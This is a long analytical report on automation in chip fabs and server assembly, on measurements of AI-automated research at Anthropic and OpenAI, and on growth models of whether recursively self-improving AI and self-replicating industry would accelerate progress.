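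### Deployed systems and plans for autonomous fabs

SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, has described its plans in the most detail. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, vice-president Do Seung-yong said the company wanted an "autonomous fab" by 2030. According to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 추진…"AI로 제조 혁신* (2026), the factory would learn and make decisions by itself and greatly shorten the time from design to mass production.

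The systems already in use are more modest. Do says AI has cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half (김, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진*). SK Hynix also tests production flows and process conditions in a virtual copy of the fab before changing the real one. Do expects the stock of spare parts to fall by 30%, partly because of mobile robots that would also handle chemicals and help with maintenance.

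The claim of "more than half" doesn't show how much output rose. If a machine stood idle for maintenance 10% of the time and AI halved that, it would be available 95% of the time instead of 90% and could process about 6% more wafers. If AI only helped engineers write up their analysis sooner, output might not change.

People still make the important decisions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix bets on 3-D stacking as next frontier in AI memory* (2026) reports that in September SK Hynix was using an AI platform in its fabs, along with safety-monitoring robots and drones that work at height. A system to detect production problems, find their causes and recommend responses was still in development, and employees would make the final decisions. On King's scale of autonomy, this is closer to level 2 than level 3.

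Samsung announced in October 2025 that it would build an "AI factory" with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs to connect chip design, production and quality control. The plan and the large GPU purchase are not evidence of a measured improvement.

### Robots that assemble AI servers

Once the chips are packaged, workers and machines mount them on boards, add cooling and cables, and build the boards into racks. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, does much of this work. Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of making 40% of the world's AI servers and aims to reach 45% as early as 2027.

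Foxconn's humanoid project in Houston, Texas, is a documented case of AI-controlled robots helping to build AI hardware:

| Date | Reported plan or state |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Foxconn and Nvidia discuss humanoids for the Houston plant, with a target of early 2026 |
| October 2025 | Foxconn confirms that it will use humanoids in the plant |
| April 2026 | A Foxconn engineer says it will put fewer than ten on a server line that month |
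| October 2026 | Foxconn has more than ten at its Texas sites "for internal use" |

The first two entries come from The Star's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025). *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) describes the April plan for the robots to help assemble servers that use Nvidia's GB300 chips. At a conference the month before, Foxconn had shown a wheeled model that moved parts and fastened screws.

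The latest figure, about ten robots, comes from Brand Cheng, who chairs a Foxconn subsidiary. According to Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026), the subsidiary also introduced two wheeled models in October, including one that bends at the waist to load and assemble parts. Cheng did not say how many of the robots work on production lines or what share of the tasks they do. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so about ten robots can't yet have much effect on output.

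Foxconn also plans to use other kinds of robots there. In March 2026, The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reported that software from the startup Skild AI would run robots on the Houston server lines. Most industrial robots repeat one programmed task and need a lot of engineering to switch to another. Skild says its model removes this limit, but the announcement gave no error rates or assembly times. A Fortune (2025) article on Foxconn's robot venture with Alphabet's subsidiary Intrinsic noted that human labour is still often the better choice for manufacturers that need flexibility. AI server manufacturers need a lot of it because the servers change with nearly every new chip.

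Foxconn's revenue rose 46% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of AI servers, so the company expanded quickly with almost no humanoid robots. More robots might lower its labour costs, but they would not increase server output if chips and memory ran out.

### The limits on supply in late 2026

**Memory.** AI chips need stacks of fast memory close to the processor. In August 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said that the memory shortage could last until the end of 2030 (*SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, The Korea Times, 2026). The company's plant in Indiana won't begin volume production until the third quarter of 2029. The first cleanroom at a much larger site in South Korea should be ready by February 2027 (Han, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*, 2026). SK Hynix has brought that site's schedule forward by 12 years, yet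 it warned that even faster construction would not meet the expected demand (Wang, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, 2026). Memory makers profit from high prices and may overstate how long a shortage will last, but SK Hynix is also investing its own money on the basis of that forecast.

Better design could relax this limit by reducing the memory a chip or an AI model needs for each task. Faster experiments could raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If a fab raised its yield from 60% to 75%, it would sell 25% more memory from the same wafers. Construction robots would help only with later fabs, and SK Hynix says building faster is not enough.

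**Advanced packaging.** TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places processors and memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them. According to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, Wei said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, although TSMC greatly expands its capacity every year. A chip designer could switch to a rival's method, such as Intel's EMIB, but would have to design the chip around it. TSMC is also testing a method that uses large panels, currently on a pilot line. In April it expected to put this method into production "a couple of years later", and faster experiments could bring that date forward. More robots would help less, because machines already place and join the chips, and the shortage is of equipped plants.

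**Lithography machines.** TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. This suggests that lithography machines are not delaying TSMC's current plans, but it doesn't show that toolmakers could supply a sudden surge. An extreme ultraviolet machine, the kind used for the finest layers, fills 40 freight containers, according to VerWey.

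Design improvements can increase the number of chips each machine produces. TSMC's A13 process will shrink A14 designs by about 6% in area, which allows roughly 6% more chips per wafer. Faster experiments could reduce the number of exposures a layer needs. General-purpose robots probably wouldn't help much until they could make the machines' precise optical parts, which are much harder to produce than the gears in a humanoid's joints.

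Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of TSMC's January 2026 call, reports that management saw wafers, not electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI, because large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier. By October, TSMC had sent teams to check progress at data centres in the United States and reported encouraging results. TSMC hears about power from customers who want more wafers, so its view is weak evidence about smaller companies or particular local grids.

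Better chip design is the most direct way to ease a shortage of electricity. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25% to 30% less power than its current 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. If power use per chip fell by the same proportion across the whole data centre, the same electricity could run 33% to 43% more chips. Robots could help to build power stations and lines, but they would not speed up permits. Faster laboratory experiments could lead to better batteries or solar cells, but these would add power only after factories had made them and crews had installed them.

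## Measurements of automated AI research

AI researchers can run a closed experimental loop on chips they already have. They design a change to the program that trains a model, build the model with a training run, and test it with an evaluation, in which software marks its answers to a set of tasks. Because every step is a program, an AI agent can carry out the whole loop without a robot. If the resulting model then does better research, the work is also part of an AI feedback loop.

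### Computing time as the experimental limit

Experiments on AI models still need chips, electricity and time. Suppose a laboratory sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment occupies 100 of them for two days. The laboratory can finish at most 50 experiments a day, even if agents cut the time needed to write one from a week to an hour. To learn faster, it would have to choose better experiments, shrink them, or speed up the training code.

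A method that works in experiments on a small model may fail on a large one. Two runs of the same design also differ slightly by chance, so researchers may have to repeat a run to confirm a small gain. Training a leading model takes months, so even a good idea can take a while to be used in one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits ease. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the paper reports, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. That increase made up for about 85% of the drop. The pattern fits a shortage of chips, although researchers who could no longer use Astra might have moved their experiments to other models even without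 a shortage.

### Code and research work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks the true share may be higher, because its records miss some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. But the measure counts a line of a minor script the same as a line that changes how a model learns.

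The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If engineers spent half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needed both in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. So the eightfold rise suggests that the proportions changed and engineers now produce code they would not have bothered to write before.

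In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so they did not save four years of anyone's work.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a calculation in which the eightfold figure fits two very different situations. In one, coding has become at least 23 times as fast, but extra code adds little because other work holds researchers back. In the other, coding has sped up much less and extra code adds a lot. The amount of code is not enough to tell which is true. The assumptions and conclusion are Thomas Kwa's, and others at METR disagree with them.

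In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index grades research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

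Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A model could rate AI work too generously, and staff may not record every correction they make to that work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI and the lack of a standard method across companies.

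An index that counts tasks above a threshold can also jump after a small improvement. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a slightly better model could have moved them all into that category by August. Leading 26% of the work does not mean research is 26% faster, because the tasks that Claude leads may not be the ones that limit a project's speed.

### Tests with a fixed goal, and open research

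Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing checks that the results are correct. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which makes the test a small closed experimental loop. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

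The factor of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns that it is not a speedup of real training. Engineers have already optimized the code that trains leading models, leaving much less waste to remove. The comparison between models is still fair because they all start from the same code. The comparison shows rapid progress on a task with a clear score and quick results.

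In another study, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and gave them more freedom by letting them design every experiment themselves. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

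If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that the agents were better per hour. But a laboratory can add agents far more easily than researchers. A more serious weakness is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and those tasks are a large part of research.

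Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in research, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model was shown the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

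In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

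Because the papers were unpublished, the agents are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two projects are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

### OpenAI's research intern

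In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI did the measuring itself, and its definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These interventions ranged from one-line hints to long repairs, so agents may still have saved a lot of time on these tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successful tasks and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain.

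OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Either trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate can stay flat while the agents get better if researchers hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and it can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid both problems.

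By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day, roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. Researchers were using more agents by then, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced. Plans take less text than code, so this share by itself is a poor measure of how much agents contribute to decisions. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities.

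### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

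In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR then made its own estimate. From August to October 2026, it spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

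The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if only the public models are counted, a single jump at Mythos could explain the data, with no change in the rate before or after it.

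METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace rose by a factor of 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose by a factor of 3. So METR's doubling, which compares two periods, doesn't contradict Anthropic's August statement, which compares research with and without AI.

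METR says the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful models have become. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that removing it makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating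 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into the data.

METR also looked for limits that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more data. OpenAI's view that computing power restricts research can also be true, since better methods can still speed up research that a shortage of chips is slowing.

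### From more automated work to better models

Large gains in activity at Anthropic have gone with a much smaller gain in the pace of progress:

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 | Work with and without AI |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, October 2026 | About 12 | Work with and without AI |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 | Spring 2026 with 2024 |
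| Growth of the benchmark index | 1.9 | The year since October 2025 with the period before |

The first two rows are the weakest evidence. The March figure is the median answer of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls about the company's best internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the October figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because how fast one person works differs from how fast the company does.

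METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a separate survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools made them a median of 3 times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may spend part of the time they save on less important tasks.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary software development, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work on each release. This estimate is rough because 180% is the largest effect they found and some of the extra activity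 may have produced code of little value.

At Anthropic, too, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and staff now have more ideas than they can pursue. The company has begun to automate review, and estimates that an automated check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If people still have to do the rest of the review, writing code faster will add little.

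More automation has therefore probably sped up AI progress at one leading company, but by a factor closer to two than to eight or twelve. The evidence for this link is much better than in mid-2026, when it consisted mainly of the companies' own counts of code and agents. It still depends on one partly redacted assessment, and no comparable outside study covers OpenAI. The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to future progress because it is already close to its maximum. Further acceleration depends more on whether AI can choose good experiments and get more from each hour of computing, and on whether new improvements become harder to find, which growth models try to capture.

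At double the pace, the models used in chip design would improve as much during an 18-month project as they used to in three years. The benefit should be largest for tasks that software can check, such as rewriting a circuit without changing its output, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. The estimate gives little reason to expect equally fast gains in choosing an architecture or finding out why a first sample fails. Better models also can't shorten the months a chip spends in the fab, so until the chips they help design reach data centres, any gains from faster AI research have to be made on chips that are already designed.

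## Growth models of AI that improves and builds its own hardware

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to study what would happen if AI did all of that work, including designing and manufacturing chips. In these models, the outcome depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on whether better AI can speed up physical steps such as experiments and construction.

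### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three AI feedback loops by the work that AI takes over. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other software, which lead to better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the lithography machine maker ASML, and the improved chips run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running fabs, so the number of chips grows.

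They expect AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and needs physical tests. Chip production also needs capable robots, so they expect AI to take that over last.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Room to increase effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates |
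|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 12 factors of ten | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make new chips | 6 factors of ten | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 5 factors of ten | 80% |

The percentages are judgements that the paper describes as very rough. Each is the chance that, once AI does all the work in one loop, progress would keep getting faster without help from the other two loops. They leave out regulation, conflict and any other human decision that might slow progress.

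The estimates of how much room is left for improvement are just as uncertain. In Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a companion note to the analysis of the three loops, Davidson and colleagues caution that their work is rough. For software, they assume that the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be an improvement of five factors of ten. They add seven more, which is close to a guess, for software that learns more efficiently than the brain.

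Only two of the six factors of ten of improvement in chips are possible with today's technology. The other four would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The limit on chip production is the energy people could capture on Earth.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would take 12 years to use up the room for software improvement alone. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop progress soon, but that doesn't mean progress will be fast.

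### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and let S be the research input, the effort that goes into improving the technology each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a common form, it is:

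growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportional increase per year, and k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. A lower λ means that some of the extra effort duplicates other work. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the technology advances.

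The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% less growth each time A doubles, and a company has to increase its effort by 41% to restore the old rate. Two such increases double the effort, so each doubling of effort supports two doublings of A, and r is 2.

While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, S can grow with the technology itself, because twice as much computing can run twice as many AI researchers. When S is proportional to A, the formula becomes:

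growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is improving itself.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses world population as an example of acceleration. Larger populations could farm more land and found better ways to farm it. Starting from about 200 million people, the population took roughly 1,100 years to double, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed, and Davidson et al. expect AI progress to slow eventually too, as r falls near physical limits.

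### Estimates of r for software and chips

For software, Davidson and colleagues collect Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly programs have become more efficient. The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1: 1.4 for training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating limited resources) and 3.5 for another class of problem-solving software.

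Besides improving efficiency, software progress also includes new methods that let AI do things it could not do before. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted for this and for limited computing, and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With such a wide range around the threshold, a 50% chance of acceleration is a reasonable summary, though it mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

The estimate for chips is higher. In recent decades, the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of research input, so r is about 5. But companies added equipment and experiments as well as staff over that period, and AI that only thinks can't replace all of these inputs. Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking makes up 60% of the input, so they reduce r to 3.

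They then double it to 6, because better chips also let a company train more capable AI, and reduce it again to 4, because the easiest improvements have already been made. After a further reduction for the limits of current chip technology, they still consider r "comfortably above 1". Each adjustment goes in a sensible direction, but most of the sizes are guesses. The 60% matters a great deal because so much chip research happens in laboratories and fabs.

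### Physical experiments in the formula

A simple way to include experiments is to split the research input into thinking, T, and physical experiments, E:

S = T^a × E^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of thinking, between 0 and 1. If a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, a is also the share of its budget spent on thinking, so anyone with access to its accounts could estimate it.

If AI does all the thinking, T grows in proportion to A. If the number of experiments also stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(aλ − β), so progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. If r is 5, thinking has to make up more than 20% of the research input.

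The next table shows how fast progress would be for three values of a, with r = 5 and λ = 1. In each case, the first doubling of chip performance takes two years, roughly the current pace. Twenty doublings are a millionfold improvement, which is all that Davidson and colleagues estimate is still possible for chip technology.

| Share of thinking (a) | a × r | Change in growth rate after each doubling | Time for 20 doublings |
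|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 32% faster | 8 years |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 7% faster | 22 years |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 3% slower | 57 years |

At a constant pace, 20 doublings would take 40 years. With a share of 0.30, progress accelerates, but so slowly that the growth rate doubles only after ten doublings. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to cause an explosion in the everyday sense.

Robot-run experiments could give E a one-time increase. In the published comparisons, the median closed loop needed only a sixth as many experiments for the same result. If that held across all of chip research, E would be six times as large. With a share of 0.15, progress would then be 4.6 times as fast at every stage, and the 20 doublings would take about 12 years instead of 57, although progress would still slow slightly after each one. That is faster than the case with a share of 0.30, in which progress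 accelerates. But a sixfold gain across all of chip research is a very generous assumption, because most of those comparisons used weak reference methods.

E could also keep growing because better AI can build and run ever more laboratories. If experiments that grow in proportion to A make up a share b of the research input, the condition becomes (a + b) × r greater than 1. With a share of 0.15 for thinking and 0.10 for these experiments, the result is 1.25 and progress accelerates. The robots would have to supply more furnaces, test chips and measuring instruments each round, because faster software on the same equipment would only give another one-off gain.

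Davidson and colleagues would object that the fixed-experiment case is too pessimistic even without robots, because better chips lead to more capable AI as well as more copies of it. If that doubles the effect on thinking, a share of 0.15 gives 1.5 instead of 0.75. The doubling depends on whether a more capable AI can learn much more from each experiment. Evidence on this from the language-model agents in laboratory searches is mixed so far.

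### When thinking cannot replace experiments

In the formula above, enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If thinking's share is 0.30, a thousand times as much thinking raises the research input eightfold with no additional experiments. This assumption may be far too optimistic, because researchers eventually have to put a new material in a furnace to see how it behaves.

A more pessimistic version combines thinking and experiments as in Amdahl's law. If thinking starts as 30% of the work, speeding it up without limit raises the research input by at most a factor of 1/0.70, or 1.43. After that one-off gain, the input stops growing while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows however high r was initially. Only more experiments, or more informative ones, would then help.

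The truth probably lies between the two versions, and where it lies matters as much as r does. Researchers have tried to measure how easily extra thinking can replace computing time for experiments in AI software, but Cunningham and colleagues say the findings are inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Chip companies could answer a similar question about engineers and test wafers.

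Software progress may also depend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that many improvements in training methods have mainly helped large models. In the extreme case, better software would add nothing until a company had more chips to use it on. Automated software research would then produce a burst of progress and stall until fabs made more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* also lists limits on computing and data as reasons software progress might slow.

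### Several loops at once

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate together. An AI company's research capacity depends on its software multiplied by its chips, so their growth rates add. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chips. If research capacity grows by 10% a year, software grows by about 6% and chips by about 7%. Together they raise research capacity by about 13%, more than the 10% that produced this growth, so progress accelerates.

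For this reason, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the r values of the loops and compare the total with 1. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. They also point out that the loops may all be weak for the same reason, for example if extra intelligence adds little to research.

In 2025 they relied on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that was not yet published. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a general model. It covers any number of research fields that make one another more productive. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the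 model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, completely automated software research and 5% automation in other fields led within six years to a "singularity", the point at which the equations give infinite output and the model no longer describes anything real. Limits on single inputs did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The useful finding is that a little automation outside software can matter a lot, because it affects fields that would otherwise hold the rest back.

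Delays determine how such growth would unfold from year to year. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated chip production slowly speeds it up. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and hardware later drives further progress. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

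The rapid scenario depends on that last step. According to the paper, fabs can often start making a new chip design without delay, but an improvement to ASML's lithography machines has to wait until someone builds and installs the new machines. AI would have to invent faster ways to do this work, and someone would have to test them in real fabs.

### The strength of the software loop in 2026

The simulation assumes completely automated software research, which no company has yet achieved. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the software loop is now. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Their condition has three factors:

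returns to research × gain in research per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better software > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the first factor to 1 because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last to 6.5, the number of ECI points gained each time effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The condition then holds if one more point of ECI raises research productivity by at least 15%.

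Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, but they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

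The threshold is sensitive to how fast AI software has really been improving, and published estimates differ widely:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point of ECI |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list all three estimates of the yearly gain but use the lowest. With the highest estimate, the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than software improves, the returns to research are below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

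METR's October measurements, a rough check that doesn't rely on staff opinions, suggest that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 3% per point, well below every threshold in the table. The staff's later, informal estimate of a twelvefold gain would pass the 15% threshold if it also applied to 16 points, but it was for a newer internal model, which presumably scores higher.

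In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration. The gain per point may also be rising as AI takes over longer tasks. It could fall again if AI improves only some parts of the software. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, even perfect code would run only twice as fast. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down until AI could also improve the other parts.

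This calculation doesn't test the chip loops, because Cunningham and colleagues hold computing fixed and leave hardware research for later work. They expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop. But the economic loop already operates within companies, without robots or AI-designed hardware, because better AI brings in customers and investors, whose money buys more chips.

### The industrial explosion

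The chip production loop needs machines that can build more machines. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. If a set of robots and factories can build a complete copy of itself, two sets can build two copies in the same time. Growth then continues at a constant rate even without new discoveries, and any improvement in the robots raises that rate.

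The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of growth models. Automating production so that machines can replicate themselves raises growth dramatically across the models they consider, but automating research alone may not.

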